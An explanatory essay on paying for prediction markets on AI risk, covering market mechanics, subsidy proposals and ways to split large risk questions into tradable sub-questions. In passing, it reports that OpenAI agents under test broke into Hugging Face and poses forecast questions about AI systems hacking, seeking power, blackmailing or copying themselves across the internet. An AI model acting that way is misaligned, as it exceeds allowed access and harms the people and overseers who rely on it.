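# Paying for prediction markets on neglected AI capability and risk questions

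## What a market price is, and why most AI risk questions have none

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. The Iowa Electronic Markets have offered such contracts on American elections since 1988. The two largest exchanges today are Kalshi, which is regulated in the United States, and Polymarket, which grew offshore using cryptocurrency. Both take bets mainly on sport, but also on elections, interest rates and which company will have the best AI model next month. People who never trade use the prices as forecasts.

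Most questions about AI risk have no market price, because too few people trade on them or because no market exists. A funder can try to buy a price with a subsidy, which is money the funder is willing to lose so that others trade and reveal what they know. Whether the subsidy is worthwhile depends on what a price is and who produces it.

### How a contract trades

Suppose a YES contract costs 5 cents on the question "Will AI agents, acting without step-by-step human direction, carry out a cyberattack causing at least $10 billion in losses before 1 January 2032?" (This price and every other figure given for this sample question are invented.) The contract pays $1 if the answer is YES and nothing if it is NO. Someone else takes the other side by paying 95 cents for a NO contract. The exchange holds their combined $1 until resolution, the official decision that the contract ended YES or NO,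 and then pays it to the winner.

A trader who thinks the chance of such an attack is 8% will buy a YES contract at 5 cents, because it is worth 8 cents on average. A trader who thinks the chance is 2% will buy a NO contract at 95 cents, because it is worth 98 cents on average. Buying YES pushes the price up and buying NO pushes it down until the two roughly balance, which is the basic case for reading 5 cents as 5%. Traders don't have to wait until 2032 to profit. If the news gets worse next year and the price rises to 9 cents, someone who bought YES early can sell at a profit, so the price can respond to news long before the contract resolves.

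Buyers and sellers seldom turn up at the same moment, so an exchange keeps an order book, a running list of standing offers. For the sample question it might look like this:

| Offers to buy YES | Offers to sell YES |
|---|---|
| 2,000 contracts at 4 cents | 1,000 contracts at 6 cents |
| 5,000 contracts at 3 cents | 1,500 contracts at 9 cents |
| 10,000 contracts at 1 cent | 2,000 contracts at 15 cents |

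The spread is the gap between the highest buying offer and the lowest selling offer, here 4 and 6 cents. Readers of these markets usually take the midpoint as the probability, as the magazine Asterisk (2026) notes, which gives 5%. Depth is the amount on offer at and near the current price, and this order book has hardly any. A trader with $195 can buy everything on sale at 6 and 9 cents, after which the cheapest seller wants 15 cents and the midpoint is 9.5%. That one trader has nearly doubled the published probability of a $10 billion cyberattack, though nothing has happened in the world to change the risk.

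A market like this, with few traders and little depth, is a thin market. Wide spreads and uninformative prices are the normal result, according to Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*

Spreads can be wide on real contracts too. In early November 2026, on Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, YES cost 68.3 cents and NO cost 37.3 cents for a valuation between $1.50 and $1.75 trillion. Buying NO at 37.3 cents amounts to selling YES at 62.7, so the spread was 5.6 cents. The page showed a probability of 65.5% at the top (the midpoint), 68% in its questions and answers, and 62.8% in its commentary. A 5.6-cent spread hardly matters for a contract priced around 65 cents, but on the sample question it would be larger than the price itself.

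In the extreme case, a listed price has no trading behind it. In July 2026 a tracking page, Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December*, showed contracts on an unnamed "Company B" and "Company D" at 50 cents, with a volume of $0.00. The 50 cents was a placeholder rather than an estimate of even odds.

### Whether 5 cents means 5%

Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that prices can put to use important knowledge scattered among people who will never meet, and prediction markets rest on the same hope. In an example that Eli Dourado's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* retells, somebody finds a valuable new use for tin, its price rises, and people everywhere use less of it without knowing why. The knowledge relevant to the sample question is also scattered. An insurer knows what large cyber claims cost, an incident responder knows how much of their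 work attackers already automate, and a tester at an AI company knows what the unreleased models can do. They may never write a joint report, and some of them could not legally do so, but each could in principle move a price by trading.

*Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2004) shows that, in a simple market, the price equals the share of traders who think the event is more likely than the price implies. Each trader in this market has a fixed budget unrelated to their opinion, cares only about expected profit, and is too small to move the price. They stake their entire budget on YES if their own probability is above the price, and on NO if it is below. At 5 cents, a dollar buys 20 YES contracts but only about 1.05 NO contracts. Every YES needs a matching NO, so the market balances when $19 is staked on NO for every $1 on YES. That means 5% of traders put the probability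 above 5%, and 95% put it below. In general, π = P(q > π), where π is the price and q is a trader's belief.

This fixes the share of traders on each side of the price, but not how far their beliefs are from it. If 95% of traders are certain that no such attack will come and the other 5% put the probability just above the 5% price, the average belief is about 0.25%. If the 95% put it just below the price and the rest are certain that the attack will come, the average is about 9.75%. In general, when the price is π, the average belief lies between π² and 2π − π².

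Manski regards prices near zero as very informative because the interval there is narrow. It is 9.5 percentage points wide at a price of 5 cents, compared with 50 points at 50 cents. For a catastrophe, width seems the wrong measure. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention cares about ratios, and the top of the interval at 5 cents is 39 times the bottom.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that Manski had chosen the worst case, because people do not normally stake everything they have on a small disagreement. Suppose instead that traders have logarithmic utility, meaning each extra dollar matters less to someone who already has more. A trader with wealth y who believes the probability is q, when the price is π, then buys y(q − π) / [π(1 − π)] contracts, an amount proportional to the gap between belief and price. When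 purchases equal sales, the price is exactly the average belief, weighted by wealth if richer and poorer traders disagree. Under other attitudes to risk, the price only approximates the average. In simulations where beliefs spread over ten percentage points, the price was typically within one percentage point of the average.

They also compared market prices with 1.4 million probabilities from Probability Football, a contest in which players state each team's chance of winning. The prices were close to the players' average. Where the two differed, unlikely winners traded somewhat below the average belief.

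The reply is convincing for a contract at 40 cents with plenty of trading. But Wolfers and Zitzewitz warn that prices may be less reliable near $0 or $1, when beliefs are very dispersed, or when something holds back trading, and all three problems plausibly affect the sample question. A one-point error, which they treat as small, is a fifth of a 5% estimate. The direction of a price change is still informative, since in every model they tried a higher price went with a higher average belief.

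Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) called the dispute a red herring. It argued that supporters of prediction markets had claimed that prices predict events well, not that they give the average opinion of traders, and that Manski had not shown that anything else predicts better. (Manski did propose surveys that pay people for accuracy, but he did not test them against a market.) The argument is fair, but it makes the case for markets depend on their track record, and a market that few people have traded has little of one.

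### Who would trade

Tin has a price because people need it, but nobody needs a contract on a cyberattack. *Why prediction markets aren't popular* (Works in Progress, 2024) attributes the markets' unpopularity to this lack of demand. It divides the traders in any market into savers, gamblers and "sharps".

Savers stay out of prediction markets because, unlike shares and bonds, which grow in value over time, these markets only move money from losers to winners, minus fees. Gamblers want a thrill soon, so a contract that may not pay until 2032 suits them poorly. In late March 2024, bettors had staked £5,190 on the winner of that summer's Wimbledon and £227,421 on a match then in progress at the Napoli Cup, between players ranked 87th in the world or lower.

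Funders want to attract sharps, the professionals who profit from better analysis, but sharps need other traders to profit from. Suppose a specialist studies the sample question for a month and concludes that the true chance is 8%. In the order book above, they can buy 1,000 contracts at 6 cents, with an expected gain of 2 cents each. The next contracts cost 9 cents, more than the specialist thinks they are worth. The expected profit from the month's work is therefore $20, which might not be paid until 2032.

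The problem gets worse if only sharps are left. According to the no-trade theorem, nobody trades if all traders are rational and all of them know that the others are too. Someone who wants to buy YES at 6 cents presumably knows something, so the sensible response is to refuse to sell at that price. Works in Progress calls this limiting case unrealistic, and it is, but a market of specialists gets closer to it. On the sample question, the keenest buyer could well be somebody who has watched an unreleased model at work. An outsider who suspects this will ask for 15 cents or not trade.

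A market with few traders offers little profit and a wide bid-ask spread, which deters new traders and keeps the price noisy. Readers then have no reason to quote the price, so potential traders are less likely to hear about the market. According to Asterisk, a news story must already be large before it draws enough traders to produce a useful probability, so prediction markets can monitor known risks but do not detect new ones. Kalshi's regular questions on COVID cases and vaccination in 2021 averaged $8,000 each, and no hospital system or disease agency seems to have adopted them.

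Regulation is the usual alternative explanation. Works in Progress doubts it, since Britain allows such markets and still has few outside sport. The law could matter more for the sample question, because it involves a cyberattack, which is illegal. According to Works in Progress, American rules bar contracts on terrorism, war and activity that is illegal under federal or state law.

Prediction markets have become popular since that 2024 title, but nothing in the boom contradicts the Works in Progress conclusion that liquid markets across a wide range of important topics will not appear without expensive subsidies. *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026) reports that Kalshi alone handled about $142 billion in the third quarter of 2026, some $68 billion of it in parlays, which are bets that combine several outcomes. The boom came from gamblers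 betting on sport, which Asterisk puts at roughly 90% of Kalshi's volume. Meanwhile, volume in the median market that Asterisk counts as potentially useful fell from $81,000 around the 2024 American election to $42,000 in early 2026.

### What traders could bet on in 2026

AI does have markets. In its review of Kalshi and Polymarket up to early March 2026, Asterisk found "some dozens" of them, with $25 million in volume, on which labs would have the top models on certain dates. It judged them too poor in quality to help anyone choose a supplier or a regulation. (The article's author runs a company that sells AI forecasting, so some discount is in order.)

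Counts with looser criteria are higher than Asterisk's $25 million. PredictMarketCap's *AI Markets* listed 550 markets and $79.1 million in bets across four platforms in March 2026, and Accrue's *which company has the best ai model end of january* shows $29.0 million on a single Polymarket event. Asterisk first excluded whole categories of market it considered never useful, which may explain part of the difference. Its total is best read as one reviewer's tally, though the other listings support its findings about the markets' subject matter.

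The volumes below come from the wallet app Solflare for January, from a copy of Kalshi's science page that Longterm Wiki saved in February, and from Struct's *openai announces it has achieved agi before 2027* for June. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI system as capable as a person.

| Contract | Platform | Volume | Month (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US confirms that aliens exist before 2027 | Kalshi | $8.95 million | February |
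| Anthropic has the best AI model at the end of June | Polymarket | $1.82 million | June |
| Top AI model in January | Kalshi | $1.12 million | January |
| When OpenAI will achieve AGI | Kalshi | $507,000 | January |
| OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 | Polymarket | $78,000 | June |
| New York Times wins its lawsuit against OpenAI | Kalshi | $40,000 | January |

The June contract on AGI had drawn 504 traders. By November, the standard AI market was still a bet on the best model at the end of the month. DeFi Rate describes a Polymarket market on which company would have the best model and a Kalshi market on which model it would be.

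Other venues offer slightly more choice. Manifold uses play money and lets its users write the questions. Its traders gave about even odds that AGI would arrive before 2036, according to The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*. Metaculus collects forecasts from a crowd without trading, so it publishes probabilities but no prices. On 31 August 2026 the news site PYMNTS and the exchange Crypto.com opened a regulated market on AI's impact on people and businesses, a different subject from the monthly ranking. Webster (2026) announced it in *AI Disruption Has Plenty of Opinions. Now It Has a Prediction Market*. Very few markets cover safety itself. Cairn Wiki's *Kalshi* (2026) found only a few contracts on that exchange, about research pauses and regulation.

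In January 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, tried listing the questions that important disagreements depend on. His AI questions were whether the bubble will pop, whether scaling up current methods will be enough to reach AGI, whether AI will be misaligned (pursuing aims its makers did not intend), and whether selling American chips to China will help it win the AI race. He noted that some questions on his wider list are distant, some are conditional on a decision, and some are hard to resolve. Exchanges have little reason to work on such questions while sports betting brings in so much money. The bubble question has since acquired a price. In October, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) reported that Polymarket traders gave a 6% chance that the bubble would burst by the end of the year. Anyone can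 check share prices for signs of a burst bubble, but there is no such price to check for misalignment.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the independent evaluator METR described the following month. There is no sign that any market had priced such a break-in beforehand, though a small contract could have escaped notice among the several hundred on AI.

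## Deciding whether a market is worth paying for

### Three proposals for buying a price

In 2025 a Polymarket trader tried to raise $55,000 for better AI markets. Polymarket pays traders to keep competitive offers open, but it was spending only $5 a day on its market about AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which had few offers as a result. The $55,000 would have paid for $30 a day on ten markets for six months, in the hope of attracting the successful traders who ignore thin markets. Polymarket pays these rewards daily, so a donor could have stopped at any point. (The trader stood to gain from the payments, said so, and offered to stay out of the markets concerned.)

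Nuño Sempere, whose organisation Sentinel scans the news for signs of large catastrophes, suggested spending on a much larger scale in *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*, with $1 million of liquidity for each of 100 questions on the future of AI. Sempere thought this worth doing if money is abundant, but expected more targeted grants to forecasting organisations to be more efficient. The two budgets are not directly comparable, because a sponsor who provides liquidity may get some of it back, while Polymarket's rewards are gone once paid.

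The third proposal, from the blog Empiricrafting's 2026 post *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, is for AI labs, large technology companies and donors to sponsor markets on AI capabilities and on employment and wages in particular occupations one, two and five years ahead. Students could then see which jobs traders expect to shrink, and governments could see which workers to retrain and for what. The employment and wage contracts would settle on official American statistics, which cover about 830 occupations. The employment forecasts would not separate AI's effect from other causes. The proposal has no budget, because nobody knows how much sponsorship a market needs for its price to be informative.

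None of the three seems to have found a funder. A smaller experiment did in 2023, when its organisers put about $6,000 into six Polymarket questions, including one on the size of GPT-4. Polymarket rejected other questions it had initially agreed to list, because it wanted markets that would end soon and spread widely online.

Sponsoring a market has since become easier. Polymarket now lets outsiders add to its rewards on a market they choose, according to TradeInformer's *What are Sponsor Rewards on Polymarket and how do they work?* The Defiant's *Polymarket Traders Vote on Jesus' Return* reports that one early user accidentally added $70,000 to the rewards on whether Jesus Christ will return before 2027, more than the total requested in the 2025 proposal for all ten AI markets.

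Donors have meanwhile become less keen on forecasting. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropy, closed its Forecasting Fund in March 2026, though it still makes some forecasting grants through other funds. It had already warned in its last call for forecasting projects, *Request for Proposals*, that it would probably support fewer projects than planned. Polymarket has started its own institute, but the grants Fortune (2026) describes, $10,000 each to 12 doctoral researchers, will pay for research rather than for market prices on AI risk.

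### What the price would be for

Sempere proposes that donors promise money in advance. A donor could commit $100 million to be released once an AI-enabled cyberattack causes more than $1 billion in damage. Even a donor who thinks this will never happen can make the promise as a hedge against being wrong. The donor could also release the money when a trusted forecast of such an attack reaches 5%, 50% or 75%, perhaps long before one happens.

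This kind of trigger needs a deep market. If a donor had promised to donate $100 million if the sample question reached 9%, the $195 trade described earlier would have triggered the donation.

A trigger can also interfere with the forecast it relies on. Suppose the chance of the attack is 60% without the donor's money and 20% with it, and the money arrives when the price reaches 50 cents. Below 50 cents no money is coming, so the contract is worth 60 cents and traders buy. At 50 cents the money arrives, the contract is worth 20 cents, and they sell. No price matches the contract's value, and the market could stay just under 50 cents with the defence unfunded. A 5-cent trigger avoids the problem in this case, because the contract is still worth more than 5 cents after the money arrives.

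Markets might also let outsiders see what is happening inside AI labs. *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?* argues that markets gather public information and also draw out what insiders know, so funders should perhaps subsidise the important ones. It cites Joe Biden's replacement as a presidential candidate in 2024 as a case where a price influenced events, but the markets' influence is hard to separate from that of polls, donors and party leaders. Asterisk has a better example of a price that informed outsiders. In June 2025, many experts dismissed the prospect of American strikes on Iran's nuclear programme, while markets gave a 58% chance of strikes that week and the bombers were already on their way.

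A market would need to be fairly large for a trade to be worth the risk to a lab employee's job. Drawing out secrets also has drawbacks, as the transparency proposal acknowledges. The leaked information may be dangerous, and people who expect leaks may change their behaviour for the worse.

### Putting a value on the information

Economists value information by how much it improves a decision. Suppose, using invented figures, that a group of banks can spend $10 million on a defence that will save them $100 million if the cyberattack in the sample question happens. The defence is worth buying if the chance of the attack is above 10%. The banks think the chance is 5%, so they expect to save $5 million and don't buy the defence.

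A good market would change their belief. Say there is a 0.2 chance that it would move them to 15% and a 0.8 chance that it would move them to 2.5%. (These average out at 5%, as they must. If the banks expected the market to raise their estimate on average, they should raise it now.) At 2.5% they still don't buy, so they have gained nothing from the market. At 15% they do buy, and the expected saving of $15 million exceeds the cost by $5 million. The information is therefore worth

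0.2 × (0.15 × $100 million − $10 million) = $1 million.

That is the most the banks should pay for the market. For comparison, knowing for certain whether the attack would happen would be worth $4.5 million, because it would have a 5% chance of saving them $90 million, net of the cost of the defence.

Most of the market's value comes from the chance that it moves the banks' estimate across 10%. If it could only move their estimate to 9% or 4%, with the same chances as before, the estimate would improve but the market would be worth nothing to them, because they would never buy the defence. An unreliable price also lowers the value. If a thin market trades at 15 cents when the evidence supports only 11%, the value falls from $1 million to $200,000.

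The $1 million ceiling also assumes that the banks have no other way to learn. Suppose an expert panel costing $100,000 would move their probability estimate to 13% or 3%, again with chances of 0.2 and 0.8. Its information is worth $600,000, or $500,000 after its cost. The banks should choose the market over the panel only if the market costs less than $500,000.

### The case against paying

If ten such groups faced the same decision, the market's price would be worth $10 million to them together, but each would pay at most $1 million and would rather read a price that someone else had paid for. Charging readers is difficult because, as Works in Progress points out, prices leak easily even if a sponsor tries to restrict them. A philanthropist or a government can pay on everyone's behalf, which Works in Progress accepts might be justified for some markets. It adds that the buyer may prefer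 a forecast that nobody else can see on subjects such as geopolitics.

A sponsor may also pay for news that would have come out for free. *When should prediction markets be subsidized?* treats a subsidy as a bounty. If a sponsor offers to buy YES contracts at 40 cents and sell them at 60, up to 100 contracts each way, somebody who already knows the answer can make $40. That may be worth paying for information that would otherwise stay secret, but not for information the public will hear tomorrow, or a second later. On the sample question, a sponsor might reasonably pay for what a tester has seen an unreleased model do. Paying traders for being the quickest to react to a headline about a large attack would be a waste.

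Expense is another objection. Works in Progress estimates that large trading firms would want profits in the millions, and notes that a subsidy has to reward a whole crowd, whereas a client could hire one team. Averaging five or ten people's separate estimates also captures much of the benefit of a crowd without a market. A commenter on *Why forecasting fails decision makers* estimates that returns diminish severely at around $100,000 per forecast, and warns that spending more increases the pressure to believe the result. Sempere's plan would put up ten times that for each question. The market's advantage is that the sponsor doesn't have to know in advance whom to pay, which helps a lot when the best-informed person is a stranger but very little when the field has a dozen well-known specialists.

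Extra accuracy often doesn't change decisions. According to Works in Progress, people usually act the same way at 60% as at 63%, and often at 75%. The banks have this problem if the market can only move their estimate to 9% or 4%. The objection is weaker for unlikely disasters, where going from 5% to 15% triples the expected loss, but prices are hardest to interpret at low probabilities.

Even a useful forecast may never reach the person making the decision. *Why forecasting fails decision makers* draws on the experience of the director of the Swift Centre, a British forecasting organisation, who used to advise ministers at the Treasury. It describes how a minister's office is likely to reject a percentage in a briefing as too technical. Senior officials often don't know which risks to look at, so they want help choosing the question first. The British government and the American intelligence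 agencies both closed their forecasting markets. Metaculus has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years, but according to Asterisk they have had minimal effect on institutions.

In *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a trader who once ranked first on Manifold estimates that donors in the effective altruism movement have spent close to $100 million on forecasting without tangible results. The head of the Forecasting Research Institute, which has received tens of millions of dollars of that money, replied that its work had informed important decisions but that many of the details were confidential, so outsiders can't check the claim. Donors have paid mainly for platforms and tools, and the critic says that very little of the money went to subsidising markets on important questions. The complaint is therefore weaker against subsidised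 markets than against forecasting generally.

Better forecasts could also make things worse. Attackers can read prices too, and Sempere notes that if defenders prepare for one threat, an attacker may choose another. A sponsor with an interest in the answer might pick a leading question and use the result as propaganda. If AI labs fund markets on their own risks, as Empiricrafting hopes, somebody else should probably choose the questions. On the sample question, attackers already have most of the information advantage because they know their own plans, so defenders would learn more than attackers from a single overall probability. But a market on which bank has the weakest software could help attackers choose a target.

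### Paying people instead

A funder can also pay people for forecasts without creating a market. The main options differ in what they reward.

| Option | Money on offer | What earns the money | What the buyer gets besides a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidised market | About $5,500 for six months of rewards, up to $1 million of liquidity, per question | Profitable trades and standing offers | Updates as news arrives |
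| Metaculus labour tournament | $35,000 in prizes, plus professionals' fees | Accuracy and good comments | Written reasoning |
| Expert panel | Fees to each participant | Taking part | A record of who believes what |
| Hired team | A negotiated fee | Satisfying the client | Private analysis of the client's own options |
| Essay prize | From $500 to $1.5 million | Persuading the judges | New arguments |

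The tournament complicates Empiricrafting's case for markets, since it covers much of what the blog proposes markets for, including employment and wages by occupation. Empiricrafting had dismissed Metaculus contests as having few participants and small incentives. A Metaculus employee replied below the post that this one offers $30,000 for accuracy and $5,000 for comments, and also pays forecasters from the top 0.2% of the site's users to share their predictions and reasons. However, forecasters don't risk their own money, and a fixed prize doesn't grow with the size of the error a forecaster corrects. Contest rules can also remove the incentive to update. In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026), the forecasts standing on 17 January decide who shares the $10,000, so forecasters earn nothing for updating after that date.

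Expert panels are better suited to distant or unlikely events, because traders would have to wait years for a small profit on them. Panels can also answer questions about policy, such as how much a given safeguard would reduce the risk of a cyberattack. The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed economists, AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records) about AI's economic effects. Empiricrafting calls the survey the most comprehensive of its kind, but notes that the economists had essentially nothing at stake if they were wrong. Expertise doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In the same reply to the critic, the institute's head said that most forecasters seem to have substantially underestimated progress in AI capabilities.

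A hired team can start earlier, by helping the client work out what to ask. It can then read confidential documents, estimate how the risk changes under each option, and explain its reasoning. The Swift Centre's director thinks forecasting is most useful when two people discover that their estimates are 40 percentage points apart. A market price hides that kind of disagreement because it combines everyone's view into one number. But the client has to choose the right team, and the team may tell it what it wants to hear.

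A funder can also pay for arguments by offering essay prizes. In 2022 the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered $500,000 for analysis that moved its stated probabilities past set thresholds, and up to $1.5 million for larger changes. It estimated a 15% chance that, if AGI arrived by 2070, humanity would lose control of it with disastrous results, and it set the thresholds at 7% and 35%. The fund said that such a change could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars, so it had at least tied the forecast to a decision. FTX then went bankrupt, and Beckstead, who had announced the prizes, wrote that they were very unlikely to be paid.

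A commenter on the announcement argued that a tenfold change in the expected cost of making AI safe would alter the fund's priorities as much as a tenfold change in the risk, and might be easier to achieve. The same reasoning applies to markets. If an engineer found a way to provide the banks' defence for $4 million, their existing 5% estimate would be enough to justify buying it, without any market.

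Prizes can be much cheaper. *Manifund Essay Prize* (Austin, 2026) offered $500 for the best essay on how forecasts could improve decisions, since they did not seem to be doing so. The winners listed in Manifund's *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting* include the Swift Centre director's essay and the attack on forecasting by Manifold's former top trader. Neither contains a probability that a funder could use, but both are worth reading before a funder spends $1 million to get one. AI systems may soon be cheaper than all the human options.

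### When a market is the better purchase

A market makes most sense when the funder doesn't know whom to ask. If six known experts have the relevant knowledge, paying them directly is cheaper, and they will also explain their reasons. But when the knowledge is spread among insurers, incident responders and lab employees, some of whom would never join a panel, a market can reward whichever of them turns out to be right.

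The answer should also be likely to change before the decision. Traders can respond to news within minutes, whereas a panel's report starts to go out of date as soon as the panel finishes. In March 2026, when the war in Iran escalated, the Financial Times reported that Polymarket's odds of American inflation reaching at least 2.8% had risen above 90%. Asterisk, which is otherwise sceptical of such markets, counts this speed as a benefit. A funder who makes one decision a year gains little from it.

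Before paying, the funder should write down the decision the market is meant to inform, the probability that would change it, and a reason to think the market price could reach that probability. Sempere suggests announcing the decision publicly, because forecasters work harder on questions they know somebody will use. A public price is particularly useful when several organisations have to act together and don't trust each other's experts. A funder acting alone will usually get more from a private report.

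The sample question does badly on these tests. The knowledge is scattered and the news changes constantly, but the contract may not pay out until 2032, and the banks have to decide on their defence well before then. They would probably do better to ask a panel about 2032 and pay for a market on a question that will be settled within a year or so and whose result would change the panel's answer.

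## Breaking a large risk question into parts that can be traded

"Will AI cause a catastrophe?" makes a poor contract because the answer may be decades away, people would argue over whether the question had been settled, and no winner could collect after the worst outcomes. A sponsor can instead pay for markets on sub-questions, which are narrow, checkable questions that bear on the large one and can be answered within a few years. The sample question is already one part of the catastrophe question, but it has five years to run, so it needs splitting too. Here are four invented sub-questions.

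| Subject | Sub-question | What YES would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Will an AI agent take over a test network, against professional defenders and without human help, in a government institute's published test before 2028? | Attackers may soon have the means |
| Incident | Will AI agents, acting without step-by-step direction, cause a cyberattack with $100 million in losses before 2028? | Somebody is using the means, and defences are failing |
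| Safeguard | Will the ten largest American banks all report before 2028 that they can restore their systems from offline copies within 48 hours? | An attack would cost less |
| Policy | Will the United States require a licence for AI agents with advanced hacking skills before 2028? | Fewer dangerous agents in use, or worse news about them |

Questions like these are easy to write, but it is much harder to know which answers would matter. In 2023, researchers drew up a long list of such questions for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), on topics ranging from chip factories to AI-written science textbooks.

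### Which answers would change the forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute tested a way to find out in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), interviewing 21 experts, most of them working on AI risk, and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees gave their probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then described events along the way that would change it. They had to consider each event at least 10% likely, but could assume that earlier events on the same path had happened. Their answers form a conditional tree, a diagram that shows how the probability of extinction changes depending on whether each event happens. The institute's staff turned the events into 75 checkable questions, adjusting the thresholds so that neither answer was close to certain. Interviewees had been promised $1,000 if their interview led to one of the most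 valuable questions.

To score a question, the researchers asked forecasters how likely YES was and how likely extinction would be after a YES. Together with the forecaster's current estimate, those two numbers fix the probability after a NO. The score is then

[P(YES) × D(after YES) + P(NO) × D(after NO)] / H.

D measures how far an answer moves the forecaster. For a move from probability p to q, it is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)], which is zero if nothing changes. H equals −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), the average D for a question whose answer would settle the large question. The score is the share of the uncertainty about the large question that the small one should remove, on average.

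Suppose the incident question in the table has a 20% chance of YES. A YES would raise the estimate for the sample question from 5% to 15%, and a NO would lower it to 2.5%, the same changes that the banks expected from their market in the previous section. The incident question scores 10.3%. A question that would raise the estimate to 50% on a YES, but has only a 1% chance of YES, scores 4.3%, because a YES is so unlikely and a NO would barely lower the estimate.

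Eight superforecasters rated 13 of the tree questions and ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold on how informative they were. Nine of the tree questions scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions resolving by 2030, the tree questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). The highest score was 6.3%, for a question on whether AI will unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050 and the world's response will then fail to reduce the danger. The best popular question scored 0.28%.

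The ranking is less reliable than the averages make it look. The second-highest score, 3.6%, went to a question about AI systems shutting large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections or the internet by 2030. It ranked that high because of one forecaster, who gave such an event a 0.5% chance but would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The formula gives that answer a score of 25%. Of the other seven forecasters, three would not change their estimate and one would lower it. A question about experts judging extinction-level pathogens feasible and cheap had a lower average score, but the forecasters agreed more widely that it was informative. A sponsor who wants many readers to care about the price should probably prefer that kind of question.

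A question's usefulness also depends on whose beliefs the answer is meant to change. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% on average, and a separate group of 11 experts put it at 17%. The experts gave a score of 14.7% to the question of whether there will still be no "aligned" AGI (roughly, one that reliably does what people intend) by 2070, and the superforecasters gave it 0.4%. The superforecasters generally learned most from questions about concrete harms, while the experts also wanted to know about capabilities and alignment. A sponsor paying for a market to inform a group of banks should therefore ask the banks for these numbers rather than use a ranking from specialists in extinction risk.

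The scores record how far people expect to change their minds, and nobody yet knows whether those expectations are accurate. McCaslin and colleagues hope to check when the first questions resolve in 2030. One question is whether, by 2050, developers will have to disable an expensive AI system that has started hoarding resources, hacking or otherwise seeking power. Three years after the survey, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That was hacking, but the question resolves YES only if the developers also had to disable the system.

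The method takes a lot of work, with more than 20 interviews needed, and its quick screening round predicted the experts' later ratings poorly. For example, a question about AI systems buying goods on their own, which the researchers had picked at random from the bottom half of the screening results, ranked second among the experts' questions for 2030. The researchers now suggest writing only one or two questions per interview. A sponsor can also start from the existing questions, ten of which are open for public forecasts in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024).

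### Which of them to pay for

A high score doesn't guarantee that anybody will act on the answer. The market in the previous section could only move the banks' estimate from 5% to 9% or 4%. It scores 1.8%, which would have put it third in the superforecasters' ranking, but it is worth nothing to the banks. So the sponsor still has to check separately whether the answer could change a decision.

The sponsor should then look for an existing market price, which several capability questions already have. According to Astral Codex Ten, MNX, an exchange started by people from Manifold, offers a contract on the highest score any AI will reach by the end of 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Some incident questions have at least a free forecast. Metaculus users, for instance, have been predicting whether an AI will plan and carry out blackmail without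 human prompting. The gaps are more likely to be in harms and safeguards. When McCaslin and colleagues sorted existing questions by subject, 48% were about the speed of AI progress and 7% were about harms. Among the questions from their interviews, the shares were 36% and 20%.

Capability questions also become outdated quickly. The 2023 list included a question about when an AI would reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Google DeepMind's systems did so in July 2024. A sponsor paying for a two-year market has to choose a threshold well above what current models can do, or the price will stay around 99 cents for most of that time.

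Finally, someone must be able to learn the answer through research, or the subsidy will only reward luck. Even a question that is easy to settle can fail this test. The month of the first $100 million attack will be obvious afterwards, but no amount of study will reveal it now. Some questions on the 2023 list do reward research, such as how much computing per dollar Nvidia's best chip would offer in 2025, which an analyst can estimate by studying designs, factories and past prices. The list marks others as impossible to settle with reasonable effort, including how likely the first model trained with ten times GPT-4's computing power would be to send unauthorised copies of itself across the internet. Observing whether one model does this can't show whether the chance was 2% or 20%. The list suggests leaving such judgements to a council of experts, but whoever writes the contract's rules would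 then have to deal with the same difficulty.

The incident question is the best of the four invented candidates. Its answer would move the probability in the sample question past the banks' threshold, and insurers, investigators and lab testers could each find relevant information. The bank-recovery question is easy to research, perhaps too easy, because ten banks could ask each other for the answer.

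### The same harm at several sizes

A question about an incident needs a threshold, and a sponsor can fund questions at several thresholds at once. Suppose the market puts the chance of an AI-agent cyberattack before 2032 at 45% for losses of at least $100 million, 15% for at least $1 billion, and 5% for at least $10 billion, the threshold in the sample question. (All three prices are invented.) Traders can keep these prices in order. If the $10 billion contract cost more than the $1 billion one, a trader could buy YES on the smaller loss and NO on the larger for less than $1 in total, and at least one of the two would pay $1.

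Dividing neighbouring prices shows how harm grows. Here an attack that reaches $1 billion has a one-in-three chance that it, or another attack before 2032, reaches $10 billion. A sponsor who could only afford the two smaller thresholds might notice that the price falls to a third between them and assume another fall of the same size, which gives 5% for $10 billion. This amounts to assuming a power law, in which each tenfold increase in size divides the probability by the same number. (Strictly, the rule should apply to the expected number of attacks rather than to the chance of at least one. If attacks arrive independently, the estimate is then 4.3%.)

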